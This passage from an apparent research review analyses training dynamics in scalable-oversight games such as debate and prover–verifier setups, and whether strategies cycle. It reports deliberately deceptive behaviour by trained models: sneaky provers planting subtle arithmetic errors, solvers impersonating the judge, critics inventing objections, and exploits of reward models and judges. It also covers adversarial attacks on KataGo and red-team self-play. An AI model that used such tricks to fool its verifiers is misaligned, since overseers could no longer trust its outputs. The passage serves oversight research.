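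They tested this on games such as tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and small versions of Go and Hex, and on the agents in AlphaStar's league. For the board games, they produced players of varying skill mainly by limiting how far a search program could look ahead. They measured width in two ways. First, they counted the loops of three to which each agent belonged. Second, they found the equilibrium mixture of all the agents, removed every agent in that mixture, and repeated the process with those that remained. Each round removes a layer of agents, and a large layer means that many strategies balance each other. Both measures were generally largest at middling skill. In *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021), Sanjaya, Wang and Yang later found a similar shape in records of more than a billion human chess games.

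Czarnecki and colleagues also prove that the middle can be enormous. If players can exchange n bits of information before the outcome is settled, then for any pattern of wins and losses among 2ⁿ strategies, the game contains 2ⁿ strategies that produce it. Each of these strategies has a number, which it signals through its early moves. The two players then look up which of them should win, and the other loses on purpose. In Go, players can exchange at least 1,000 bits this way.

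Debate easily meets the theorem's condition, because a few sentences can carry hundreds of bits and the judge may not decide until the end. Long loops among debating strategies therefore almost certainly exist. Training may not reach them, because the construction relies on players who lose deliberately, which training discourages. But a pretrained language model probably starts debate training at middling skill, where the cycles in other games are widest.

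Whether debate narrows at the top depends on the judge. If truth beats every lie and debaters take turns, the best strategies tie with each other and the top should be narrow. If the judge's verdicts form a loop, as in the earlier game with lies A and B, even perfect play requires a mixture of strategies, and the top stays wide. Height measures only success with the judge, so the strategies at a narrow top could still be dishonest.

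### Strong Go programs that lose to weak opponents

Despite the narrowing at the top, a very strong agent can still be vulnerable. One example is KataGo, an open-source Go program trained largely by AlphaZero-style self-play. It plays far better than any human, and its measured strength had grown steadily over years of training.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an attacker solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and its training took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. It steered games towards an unusual kind of position that KataGo misjudges. The attacker still won about 72% of games when KataGo's search was increased to ten million positions per move. A strong human amateur learned the method and used it to beat a top Go program in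 14 of 15 games.

If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and the value of the game is about zero, a 97% win rate against KataGo means its exploitability was at least 0.94, close to the maximum of 1. This weakness had not shown up in KataGo's games against itself or ordinary opponents.

The attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats every human who plays normally, yet amateurs can beat the attacker. This loop connects players of very different skill. Czarnecki and colleagues were unlikely to find such a loop in their board-game data, because their players came from general search programs and nobody had trained them to exploit a particular opponent. The top can therefore be narrow among ordinary strong players even if those players have serious weaknesses against unusual ones.

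KataGo may never have learned to handle these positions, because neither side had a reason to create them in self-play. In that case, forgetting is not the cause. Similarly, two honest debaters who practise only against each other might be unable to answer a kind of lie that neither has told. Training against a pool of their past versions would not help if none of those versions had told it either.

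Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first, which KataGo's developers had already begun using, was to train KataGo on hand-constructed positions resembling the attack. A newly trained attacker beat the resulting program in 91% of games. The second was to alternate between training a new attacker against the latest defender and training the defender further. After nine rounds, a fresh attacker still won 81% of games. The third replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, and an attacker beat that program in 78% of games.

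Some of the defences worked against known attacks, but none withstood an attacker trained specifically against the finished defender. Most of the successful new attacks were variants of the original attack. The defenders had apparently learned to recognise particular examples without learning to generalise from them.

Go is a favourable setting for a defence because the rules are exact, the winner is always clear and the defender is far stronger than its opponents in normal play. Debate has none of these advantages. A developer would therefore have to train new opponents against a frozen debater to support the claim of an approximate equilibrium in Buhl and colleagues' safety case, even after nine rounds of training the debater against dishonest opponents.

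### Self-play between language models

Researchers have recently begun to train language models by self-play outside oversight games, usually in short runs meant to improve reasoning or safety. Some compare opponents that change during training with fixed ones, but they seldom test whether old strategies return.

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) had one model play both sides of tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game for 400 training steps. It compared this with training against three fixed opponents: a random player and two other language models. Performance collapsed when the model trained against the random player. Training against a fixed language model improved performance at first, but the gains then levelled off. A model that trained against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite won none of its games at step 16 and 62.5% at step 384, but it gained less on reasoning benchmarks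 than the model trained by self-play.

The self-play model won between 50.9% and 52.3% of games against its own version from 16 steps earlier, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that the opponent remained challenging. These win rates alone are also compatible with cycling. The model at step 384 would beat the untrained model about 83% of the time if the small gains added up as Elo ratings do, but if the strategies were cycling, the later model might not beat the untrained one at all.

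Matches against an outside opponent give better evidence of progress. Averaged over six games, the untrained model won 18.7% of matches against Gemini 2.0 Flash, while the model trained on all three games won 59.5%. Most of the change was therefore real progress, but these win rates don't show whether the model lost some strategies and later returned to them during training.

Liu and colleagues also measured a collapse in reasoning, which was a one-way failure rather than a cycle. The player who moves first in tic-tac-toe wins more often, so without a correction a model receives more reward in that role however well it plays. SPIRAL subtracts the recent average reward for each game and role, so it rewards the model only for doing better than that average. Without this correction, the model's written reasoning fell from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its score on reasoning benchmarks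 dropped from 44% to 40%.

Self-RedTeam applies self-play to safety training, where the two sides have opposing goals, like a sneaky prover and a verifier. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), one model plays both attacker and defender. As attacker, it writes prompts meant to draw out harmful answers or refusals of harmless requests. As defender, it learns to respond well to those prompts. A separate classifier decides which side wins. The researchers prove that at a Nash equilibrium the defender gives a safe answer to every prompt, as judged by the reward model, but they do not prove that training reaches such an equilibrium.

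One study compared self-play with training each side against a fixed opponent. Against a fixed defender, the attacker came to use a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks. In self-play, no tactic exceeded 30%, and the attacks stayed varied throughout training. A defender trained on a fixed set of attacks soon handled those almost perfectly but did worse on others. A 14-billion-parameter model gave harmful responses to 74% of one set of adversarial prompts before training, 51% after training on fixed attacks and 37% after self-play. Both trained models also received ordinary instruction data to preserve their conversational ability.

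The variety of attacks at each moment does not show whether the defender forgot earlier ones, because an attacker could use several tactics at any time and still return to old ones whenever the defender had become vulnerable to them again. The researchers would have had to test late defenders against early attackers to find out. The trained defenders also remained vulnerable to opponents from outside the game. An automated multi-turn attack succeeded against the 14-billion-parameter model in 76% of cases before self-play and 66% afterwards. This result resembles the experience with Go, and it does not contradict the theorem, which covers a defender at equilibrium in a game with one prompt and one reply.

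Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, had one model act as both a "challenger" that wrote difficult instructions and a "solver" that followed them. A reward model scored the answers, and the challenger received a higher reward when the solver's score was lower. They compared the method with reinforcement learning on a fixed set of instructions. An earlier language model had written those instructions from a small set of human examples, so this baseline is close to training against a fixed challenger.

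Some of their runs degenerated into what they call "adversarial nonsense". In one common pattern, the solver answered most requests with Python code, whether or not that was helpful, because the reward model scored such answers highly. This looks more like convergence to a bad outcome than cycling, because the players had apparently found a stable way to exploit the judge.

Kuba and colleagues then gave both players an added reward for the overall quality of the exchange, so the game was no longer zero-sum. In one test, they continued training a model that already beat its original version in 40.9% of comparisons, where ties also count. The figure fell to 40.0% with the zero-sum game and rose to 43.1% with the shared reward. They report that training with this reward could continue more or less indefinitely, but they did not measure repetition or the return of old strategies. In debate, a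 shared reward would also encourage the collusion that Irving and colleagues wanted to avoid.

Performance can also decline because a game stops providing useful feedback. In SPIN, a model learns to distinguish human answers from those of its previous version, then supplies the generated answers for the next round. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *SPACE* that SPIN's benchmark scores peaked after the second round and then fell. They attribute the fall to the objective, which becomes the same for every setting of the weights once the model's answers match the human ones. The weights can then drift, much as a debater's skill at rebuttal can fade once its opponent stops lying. They restored a useful objective by scoring human and generated answers separately instead of scoring only the gap between them.

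Li, He and colleagues (2026) make the most direct claim of cycling, in *R-Diverse*. They studied R-Zero, in which a challenger writes mathematics questions that the solver should answer consistently about half the time, and the solver trains on its own most common answers. R-Zero penalises the challenger for repeating itself within a batch but keeps no record of earlier rounds. Li and colleagues argue that the challenger therefore recycles old questions, which they call "cross-iteration mode cycling". The share of new questions that another language model judged to be duplicates of earlier ones rose from 71% to 84%. The solver's average score on mathematics benchmarks peaked at 49.1 in the third round and fell to 42.9 by the fifth.

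These figures show that the challenger repeated itself, but not necessarily that it cycled. A challenger that moved from algebra to geometry and back would produce many duplicates, but so would one that got stuck on algebra. R-Zero's challenger also produced less varied output than R-Diverse's, which fits the second explanation. The solver's decline could also have another cause, since a model that trains on its own majority answers may reinforce its mistakes.

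R-Diverse adds a memory of past questions. It penalises the challenger for questions whose solutions are similar to those of earlier ones, and it fills about 30% of the solver's training data with old questions. Duplicates then fell from 59% to 53%, and the average score rose to 52.6 after five rounds. The score reached 49.9 without the penalty and 51.2 without the old questions. Li and colleagues compared R-Diverse with other self-play methods but not with a fixed challenger.

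They did, however, publish something close to a cross-play matrix, in which the solver from each round answers 200 questions from each round's challenger. The final solver answered 60.5% of the first round's questions correctly, compared with 55.0% for the solver that had just trained on that round. On the fourth round's questions, the two figures were 51.0% and 51.5%. With 200 questions, chance alone can shift a score by three or four points, so the table shows no clear sign of forgetting. It covers only R-Diverse, though, and Li and colleagues give no such table for R-Zero, where it could have shown whether the solver lost old skills as the challenger repeated itself.

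## Training runs with provers and verifiers

If training in a prover–verifier game cycled, the verifier would learn to reject one kind of wrong answer, lose that ability while adapting to another, and then accept the first kind again. Training was sometimes unsteady in the small experiments where both networks kept learning without interruption. Runs with language models look steadier, but their designers restart both models every round and keep showing the verifier the output of earlier provers.

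### Who commits first

The table lists the eight versions of the game that Anil and colleagues compared, by the order in which the players fix their strategies and the problem appears.

| Order of events | Is a complete and sound protocol an equilibrium? | Is every equilibrium complete and sound? | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier, prover, problem | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Verifier, problem, prover | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
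| Both players at once, problem | Yes | No | The verifier may ignore the prover |
| Prover, verifier, problem | No | No | The prover sends nothing informative |
| Problem, both players at once | No | No | The verifier needs no proof |
| Problem, verifier, prover | No | No | The verifier needs no proof |
| Problem, prover, verifier | No | No | The verifier needs no proof |
| Prover, problem, verifier | No | No | The verifier needs no proof |

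In the last four versions, the verifier sees the problem before it picks a strategy. It can pick "always say yes" or "always say no", whichever is right for that problem, so it never learns to check a proof.

If the prover commits first and the problem comes last, the prover has an incentive to stay uninformative. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the verifier assigns to yes. Suppose half the correct answers are yes. An uninformative prover leaves the verifier at 50%, so its loss is 0.69 on every problem. An informative prover might move the verifier to 99% when the answer is yes and to 1% when it is no. Its losses are then 0.01 and 4.6, which average about 2.3.

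This result limits what designers can borrow from GANs. Unrolling helped the GANs of Metz and colleagues because the generator's updates took the discriminator's reaction into account. In the prover–verifier game, the verifier's updates should anticipate the prover's reaction. If the prover's updates anticipated the verifier's reaction instead, the prover would be the leader and could learn to output nothing useful.

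### Why the simplest game does not rotate

Anil and colleagues prove convergence for a toy game they call the binary erasure channel, in which a prover sees a single bit and is trained to make the verifier answer 1. The prover can send "1" only if the bit is 1 and "0" only if the bit is 0, but it can send a blank in either case.

Let a be the probability that it sends "1" when the bit is 1, and b the probability that it sends "0" when the bit is 0. The two bits are equally common. Leaving out a small smoothing term, a verifier that has fully adapted to the prover answers 1 after every "1" and never after a "0". After a blank it answers 1 with probability

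(1 − a)/(2 − a − b),

which is the share of blanks that come from a 1. For the prover, a blank is therefore worse than "1" and better than "0". Gradient steps raise a and lower b. At a = b = 0.5, the verifier answers 1 after half of the blanks. At a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, it does so after only 11% of them. Once a reaches 1, every blank comes from a 0, and the verifier rejects them all.

The ranking of the three messages stays the same throughout, so *a* only rises and *b* only falls. A cycle would require one of them to reverse direction, as the discriminator's slope did in the Dirac-GAN. The proof also assumes the verifier learns much faster than the prover, so the prover always faces a verifier that has already adapted to it. The proof offers little guidance on games where a wrong answer can look just like a right one.

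The experiment on this task used small neural networks and 14 extra blank symbols. Anil and colleagues tried between 1 and 50 verifier updates per prover update and used five, which they report made training steadier. The verifier learned the right rule after about 400 iterations.

If the prover instead accounts for the verifier's reaction, gradient descent drives both a and b to zero, and the prover sends only blanks.

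### Freezing the verifier

A verifier can be accurate during training without checking anything. It may rely on a "tell", a feature of the prover's messages that happens to correlate with the right answer. To rule this out, Anil and colleagues froze the verifier and attacked it by training the prover for another 500 steps and, separately, by optimising the messages directly to make the verifier output "yes". For comparison, they attacked verifiers that had trained with a fully cooperative prover, which always argued for the correct answer.

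The researchers ran both attacks on the erasure channel and on a task of finding a blue plus in a picture. The verifiers from the adversarial game had a recall of 1.0 in all four tests, meaning that they said yes whenever yes was correct. Their precision, the share of their yes answers that were correct, was 1.0 in three tests and 0.99 against optimised messages in the picture task. The cooperatively trained verifiers also had a recall of 1.0, but their reported precision was 0.

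That last figure cannot literally be precision, because a verifier that accepts every problem whose true answer is "yes" must be right at least some of the time when it answers "yes". Anil and colleagues also call it specificity, the share of "no" problems that the verifier rejects. Read as specificity, the figure means that the cooperatively trained verifiers accepted everything when attacked.

The tests show that training produced a robust verifier at some point, but not that the verifier would have stayed robust with further training. On the erasure channel, the researchers stopped training once the verifier had learned a complete and sound protocol. In the picture task, they write that the verifier's performance "tends to fluctuate all throughout training", so they reported the checkpoint that did best against optimised messages, from the best of four runs. Choosing a checkpoint this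 way is reasonable for showing that a good protocol can be learned, but it would also hide a cycle.

The verifier had no head start in the picture task. Each player received one update per turn, and if the verifier's accuracy stayed above 75% for 20 turns in a row, the prover received more, up to 15. The proof for the erasure channel assumes the reverse. The prover's extra updates may have contributed to the fluctuations, although the task was also harder. No curve was published, so readers can't tell whether old strategies returned or the scores were just noisy.

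### One round with language models

Kirchner and colleagues added about 100,000 synthetic problems to an existing dataset of grade-school mathematics. They split the training problems at random into two equal halves, one for the prover and one for the verifier, so the two models never trained on the same problem.

Each round begins with the verifier. It learns to give every solution a score V, so that correct solutions to a problem score higher than incorrect ones. Training raises

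σ(V(correct) − V(incorrect)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference into a probability. If the correct solution scores 1.5 and the incorrect one 0.5, the verifier gives a 73% probability to the right ranking. After the first round, solutions by earlier provers replace some of the original model's, and each earlier round contributes the same amount.

The prover then trains against the finished verifier, with a small KL penalty. For each problem, it receives the helpful or the sneaky role at random and writes a batch of solutions. The researchers subtract the batch's average score from each solution's score to get V′, and assign rewards as follows:

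- If V′ is positive and the answer fits the role, the reward is V′.
- If V′ is positive and the answer does not fit the role, the reward is −V′.
- If V′ is zero or negative, the reward is −1.

Correct solutions fit the helpful role and incorrect ones fit the sneaky role. Suppose a sneaky batch has scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, so that V′ is 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. If only the top-scoring solution is correct, the rewards are −1.5, 0.5, −1 and −1. An unconvincing wrong solution gets no credit for being wrong, so this reward prioritizes convincing the verifier over playing the role.

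The "correctness-gated" reward reverses that priority. A solution that fits the role earns its score V, and any other solution earns −2. The same batch then earns −2, 1, 0 and −1, so every wrong answer earns more than the correct one.

At the end of the round, the researchers keep the prover's solutions to train the next verifier, then reset both models to their original weights.

### What changed within and between rounds

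Under the main reward, both roles became steadily more convincing to the verifier within each round, but their accuracy did not change steadily. The helpful prover mostly became more accurate, then lost some of that gain towards the end of the round. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that it did so because it shares its weights with the sneaky prover. Each round starts again from the original weights, so the repeated rise and fall, which looks like an oscillation when plotted over several rounds, does not show a prover getting worse and then recovering.

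More encouragingly, with a verifier a thousandth of the prover's size, the sneaky prover needed more training steps in later rounds before fewer than 10% of its answers were correct. To check whether shared weights were the cause, the researchers also trained separate sneaky models, with three different rewards, against verifiers from five rounds. These models also needed more steps against later verifiers. None found an exploit within 8,000 steps against a verifier a hundredth of the prover's size, except in the first round. A verifier a thousandth of the prover's size remained exploitable by two of the three attacks until round 4.

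The errors also changed. Early sneaky solutions often contained several obvious mistakes or irrelevant remarks, while later ones tended to contain a subtle flaw. In one solution from round 3, the sneaky prover calculates the gallons of paint needed to cover 1,150 square feet at 400 square feet per gallon. It divides correctly until the last step, where it writes 3.25 instead of 2.875, and so gives an answer of four gallons instead of three. Easy exploits did not return over these rounds, as they would have in a cycle.

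The rise in robustness from round to round is partly a result of the researchers' tuning, so it is less informative than it looks. They mainly adjusted the share of each earlier round in the verifier's training data, and they judged it by whether robustness increased between rounds. They tuned the share for one verifier size and reused it for other sizes and for the correctness-gated reward, which may explain why some of those runs went worse.

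### When the verifier became easier to fool

Under the correctness-gated reward, the number of steps the sneaky prover needed to fool the verifier fell from round 1 to round 3 and rose again only from round 5. For part of the run, more training made the verifier easier to fool.

Kirchner and colleagues think the helpful and sneaky roles separated too early. If the two roles' solutions differ in style, a verifier can tell right from wrong in its training data by recognising the style, without learning to check the mathematics. They trained a very small classifier to guess which role had written a solution. Under the main reward, the classifier was almost perfect by the end of the first round but close to chance throughout the last. Under the correctness-gated reward, it could easily tell the roles apart throughout training.

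The dip could be a form of rotation, in which a sneaky prover adopts one style, the verifier learns to reject it, and the next sneaky prover adopts another, as the generator of Metz and colleagues moved from mode to mode. But a single dip does not establish a cycle. The researchers did not test whether old styles returned, or whether an early verifier would have caught a later prover. Old styles stayed in the verifier's training data, so new styles are a likelier cause of the dip than returning ones. The researchers add that they may have tuned this reward poorly, or that the verifier may need more rounds.

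The verifier's size also affected training. The dynamics looked much the same when the verifier had between about 1/1,000 and 1/60 of the prover's computation. At 1/10,000, training became unstable and the provers wrote degenerate text, such as sentence after sentence about defining "useful notations". A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds, and the provers trained with it were accurate but hard to follow.

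Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a very small verifier may be unable to check solutions at all, and that a sneaky prover can easily simulate the mistakes of a verifier like itself. They cannot rule out that better settings would have fixed both cases. Instability at the smallest verifier size also does not imply that earlier strategies returned.

### A prover that can choose

In the scenario Irving and colleagues describe, an honest agent goes back to lying because lying has started to earn reward. Assigned roles prevent this, since neither the helpful nor the sneaky prover gains by switching. The sneaky prover also produces new errors in every round, so the verifier keeps getting practice.

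Kirchner and colleagues tried one version without roles, which they call "iterative Goodharting". The prover's reward is the verifier's score, which it can earn with correct or incorrect solutions, so its accuracy is closer to an honesty rate than any measure in the main experiment.

In each round, they trained this prover until fewer than 20% of its answers were correct. They then added correct and incorrect solutions from all its checkpoints to the next verifier's data. The prover's accuracy generally took longer to collapse in later rounds, although this trend partly reversed with the verifier a thousandth of the prover's size. Among verifiers up to a hundredth of the prover's size, larger ones needed fewer rounds before the prover could no longer find an exploit within 8,000 steps.

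These runs show half of the 2018 cycle, in which a prover stops giving correct answers once it finds errors that the verifier accepts. In the other half, the opponent would learn to catch those errors and push the same prover back towards correct answers. The runs did not test this because every round started with the original prover instead of the one that had stopped giving correct answers.

### The decoupled game

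Kirchner and colleagues found that provers trained for checkability solved fewer problems than provers trained only for correctness. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) tried to avoid this drop in accuracy by dividing the prover's work between two models. They first trained a solver to get correct answers and then froze it. A second model, the translator, rewrote the solver's solutions in a form that a smaller verifier could check.

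The translator also has two roles: a faithful translator must keep the solver's answer, while a sneaky translator is given the correct answer and argues for a different one. The solver and translators started from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, and the verifier from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model.

The solver got 57.0% of test problems right, and 56.9% were still right after translation. The same base model reached only 22.3% in Kim and Lee's approximate reproduction of the original game. Stable accuracy is not evidence against cycling here, because the frozen solver supplies the answers. Accuracy can hardly change as long as the translator copies them faithfully, which it did in 99.8% of test cases.

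Kim and Lee ran eight rounds and published training curves for the first two. The faithful translator's agreement with the solver rose to nearly 100%, and the sneaky translator needed more steps to succeed in round 2 than in round 1. In their reproduction of the original game, the helpful prover again lost accuracy after a while. They ended that experiment in round 4, when the sneaky prover could not match the helpful prover's scores in eight passes through the data. This looks like convergence, but they would have needed a longer run to see whether a later sneaky prover could succeed.

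A published example from the last round of the decoupled game asks how many books a library lent in total if it lent 42 yesterday and three times as many today. Before training, the faithful translator calculates 126 books for today and adds yesterday's 42 to get 168. In round 8, it calculates 126 and then states 168 without writing out the addition. The sneaky translator in round 8 writes essentially the same two steps but answers 126.

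Kim and Lee describe the later translations as generally shorter and more structured, and this one is both. It is also harder to check, because its written steps fit the wrong answer better than the right one. Kim and Lee did not measure legibility with human readers, and one example cannot establish a trend, but it illustrates how a translator could drift while its answers stay correct.

### How restarts and replay could hide a cycle

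Both language-model experiments include two safeguards against cycling. Restarting from the original weights prevents a model from gradually losing a skill over several rounds. Replaying solutions from all earlier rounds keeps the verifier training on old errors. The verifier therefore responds to the whole history of its opponents, as in fictitious play, while the prover responds only to the latest verifier.

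The amount of replay can determine whether a cycle appears. Suppose a sneaky prover can use three tricks, A, B and C, in decreasing order of how often they fool an unprepared verifier. The verifier learns to reject a trick if it accounts for at least 10% of the wrong solutions in its training data. Those data include a round 0, from before the prover's training, with none of the tricks. Both models restart each round, and the prover uses the best trick that the verifier still accepts. The table gives the trick used in each round, with a dash where none works.

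| Verifier's training data | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest round only | A | B | A | B | A | B | A | B |
| All rounds, each with twice the weight of the one before | A | B | C | – | A | B | C | – |
| All rounds, with equal weight | A | B | C | – | – | – | – | – |

Without replay, the prover alternates between its two best tricks. When each round's data has twice the weight of the previous round's, the prover repeats a longer cycle, because old tricks make up a shrinking share of the verifier's data. When all rounds have equal weight, the verifier appears to have won, but trick A works again in round 11, when its share of the data falls from a tenth to an eleventh.

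Kim and Lee use the doubling weights, so by their last round about half of the verifier's training data came from the newest translators and less than 1% from the round 1 translators. Their eight rounds might therefore have been enough to show old tricks returning, but they published curves for only two rounds, which is too few. Kirchner and colleagues give earlier provers equal weight, which keeps old errors in the training data for longer, and their attacks cover only five rounds.

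A real verifier may do better than the one in this example. If it learns to check arithmetic, it can reject errors it has never seen, so past tricks don't have to stay in its training data. The growing resistance to separately trained attackers suggests that this happened to some extent. But a verifier that had only memorized past errors would also look robust as long as replay kept the relevant ones in its training data.

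### An experiment without either safeguard

Researchers could test how much the safeguards matter by removing them, separately and then together. To test for rotation, they could keep the restarts but train each verifier only on the latest prover, then check whether it still rejects the errors of earlier provers. A verifier that had adapted to its latest opponent without learning to check solutions would accept those errors again. They could also keep the replay but let both models continue from their latest weights, to see whether a better verifier brings a dishonest prover back to correct answers.

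Removing both restarts and replay would recreate the conditions of the 2018 scenario and of the small experiments by Anil and colleagues. The prover would need the reward without assigned roles, because a prover assigned to produce errors would keep giving the verifier practice at catching them. If the prover's accuracy then settled at a high level and late verifiers still rejected early errors, restarts and replay probably contributed little to the stability of the published runs. If accuracy repeatedly fell and recovered while old errors began to fool the verifier again, restarts or replay had probably been suppressing a cycle, and removing each separately would help identify which one mattered. If accuracy fell once and stayed low, training would have converged to a bad outcome, which would point to a weakness in the verifier or the reward.

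The researchers would have to compare checkpoints on the same problems. In *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, Park, Cho and Lee (2026) show why in a cooperative setting, where a searcher collects documents and a generator answers from them. The two learned together for up to 500 steps without restarting each round, and Park, Cho and Lee then paired searchers and generators from different checkpoints. Generators seemed to do worse with documents from later searchers, even on questions for which the search had succeeded, because later searchers had also found evidence for harder questions. The decline disappeared when the comparison included only questions on which every searcher had succeeded. A verifier could likewise seem to have forgotten how to catch errors when later provers had moved on to harder problems.

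## Training runs with debaters, and how consistent their judges are

Few researchers have trained language models to debate, as opposed to prompting them. The failures in their runs look more like convergence to a bad strategy than like cycling, but most of the designs made cycling unlikely or hard to notice. Researchers can also test for cycling indirectly, by measuring how often real judges' verdicts form a loop like the one that made learners rotate in the earlier game with lies A and B.

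### A self-play run with assigned sides

In 2023, Ansh Radhakrishnan reported that Anthropic had used reinforcement learning to train its model Claude for debates with one speech per side. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), that training did not make the judge significantly more accurate.

Arnesen and colleagues then ran a longer version of the experiment with an open model, Llama 3 8B, using multiple-choice questions about short stories. Two copies of the model could read the story. One had to defend the correct answer and the other the most tempting wrong one. Each wrote an opening speech without seeing the other's, and then a second speech. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo fine-tuned on earlier human verdicts, saw only the speeches and the quotations in them, then picked a winner and gave its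 confidence.

The debaters first learned to imitate transcripts of human and GPT-4 debaters. They then learned from self-play. At each turn, the model wrote two alternative speeches for the same side, and the researchers continued the debate from each. If C₀ and C₁ are the judge's average confidence in that side after the two speeches, the model learned to prefer the first speech with probability

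σ(7(C₀ − C₁)),

where σ is the logistic function. For example, if one speech leads to 80% confidence and the other to 60%, the target is a preference of about 80% for the first. With the researchers' KL penalty, the model meets that target exactly when it has made the first speech about 16 times as likely, relative to the second, as it was before this stage.

They ran two rounds of this training. In the second round, they restarted from the imitation-trained model and combined the new pairs of speeches with the old ones, so the run had the same two safeguards, restarts and replay, as the prover–verifier runs of Kirchner and colleagues. All the checkpoints they compared came from the second round, when the training data was fixed and no opponent was adapting. A cycle could therefore only have developed from one round to the next, and two rounds are too few to show one.

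Training raised the debaters' win rate against an average checkpoint from 31% for the imitation-trained model to 67% for the fully trained one. The judge also picked the right answer 4 percentage points more often when the fully trained model debated a copy of itself than when the imitation-trained model did.

### Why ratings can hide a loop

The figures of 31% and 67% come from Elo ratings. Arnesen and colleagues had every checkpoint debate every other checkpoint twice on each question, swapping sides the second time, and fitted one rating per checkpoint. The difference between two ratings gives a predicted win rate, but these ratings cannot represent a loop in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A.

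Suppose each of five checkpoints beats every earlier one in 70% of debates, except that the fifth loses to the first in 70%. The fitted ratings would give them win rates of about 42%, 42%, 50%, 58% and 58% against an average opponent. A plot of these numbers would show modest progress and then a plateau. The ratings would also predict that the fifth checkpoint beats the first in about 66% of debates, but it wins only 30%. In a perfectly balanced loop, every checkpoint would have the same rating, so the run would appear to have converged.

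Finding a loop requires comparing individual results with the ratings' predictions. Arnesen and colleagues report that the fully trained model beat the imitation-trained one in 82.5% of debates. The two models' ratings predict about 82%, so if the 82.5% is a direct count, this pair shows no sign of a loop. There could still be a loop among the checkpoints between these two. Kenton and colleagues matched only nearby checkpoints, which left out long-range comparisons like this one.

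A smaller experiment in the same paper compared models trained with different reward formulas. The model trained with a reward based on the logarithm of the judge's confidence won 79% of debates against the imitation-trained model and 67% against a model trained by the standard method. The model trained with a reward based on the log odds won 76% and 71%. One rating per model cannot reproduce this pattern, because the first model did better against the imitation-trained opponent and the second did better against the standard one. But with a few hundred questions per match, differences of three or four points can easily arise by chance.

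### What assigned sides rule out

In each of these debates, one copy of the model defended the correct answer and the other a wrong one. This fixed the honesty rate at about half, so it could not oscillate. Judge accuracy could have oscillated, for instance if the debaters had found a trick that mostly helped the wrong side and later learned to counter it. Assigning sides also kept the debaters practising against arguments for wrong answers, as with the assigned roles in the prover–verifier runs.

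Arnesen and colleagues let the model choose a side in one test, to estimate how hard each question was. The imitation-trained model chose the correct answer 66% of the time. Repeating this test at every checkpoint would have produced an approximate curve of the honesty rate. But a model whose sides are always assigned gets no reward for choosing well, so a change in that curve would be little evidence of whether debate rewards honesty.

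The run also casts doubt on the 2018 scenario's assumption that debaters can keep liars in check by pointing out flaws. Arnesen and colleagues found that the judge was just as accurate when debaters gave only one speech each and could not reply to each other, and found little evidence that rebuttals affected the verdicts. With such a judge, a debater that forgot how to rebut would lose few debates, so training would put little pressure on it to relearn the skill. If lies then began to win, the payoffs might not lead debaters back to honesty.

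### Debaters that choose their own answers

The debaters in the run by Kenton and colleagues had more freedom. A solver wrote a solution to a mathematics problem, with any answer it chose, and a critic responded. The same model learned both roles. A weaker judge, frozen throughout training, voted eight times on whether the answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share.

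Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. By 60% of the way through training, almost all its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or the critic, and its accuracy had fallen from a peak of 72.6%. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. Training with an answer key reached 77.3%. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two-player game stable, which would also slow any cycling between strategies.

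The critic became steadily less honest during training. Its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, and early on it often did. By late training it rarely did, although most of the solutions were correct. The critic received a higher reward whenever the judge rejected a solution, whether or not the solution was right, so it had nothing to gain by conceding. One benefit of always objecting is that the critic keeps practicing how to argue against solutions.

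In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing long critiques, which the judge favoured. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably exploit the judge in this way unless the designers restrict them. They also describe a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues on easier mathematics problems, in which the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes debate training as promising but lists judge exploitation as an open problem.

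One of Kenton and colleagues' experiments bears on the second half of the 2018 cycle, in which a dishonest agent returns to honesty. They prompted the solver to give wrong answers and then trained it as usual. Its accuracy started much lower than normal but rose to about the normal peak, because solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending an error. This shows that reward can move a solver back towards correct answers. But the wrong answers came from an instruction, not from earlier training, and accuracy also recovered without a critic, so the recovery did not depend on an opponent that had learned to expose lies. When the researchers weakened the judge and prompted the critic to mislead it, the critic kept inventing errors throughout training and the judge kept accepting them.

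Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer a possible explanation for why some judges are so easily misled. They prompted models to debate programming and logic problems, without training them, and let the critic agree or disagree with the proposed answer. They tested five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge. Adding the critic helped the judge tell right answers from wrong ones in three pairs and had no measurable effect in the other two, where the critic was no better than the judge at recognising correct answers. The judge also checked the solution much less often after the critic responded, and treated the critic's objection as testimony.

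If the judge does not check objections, an invented one may work as well as a true one. Honest and dishonest critics would then earn similar rewards, and critics could drift between honesty and dishonesty during training even without a cycle in the payoffs.

### Convergence to the wrong place

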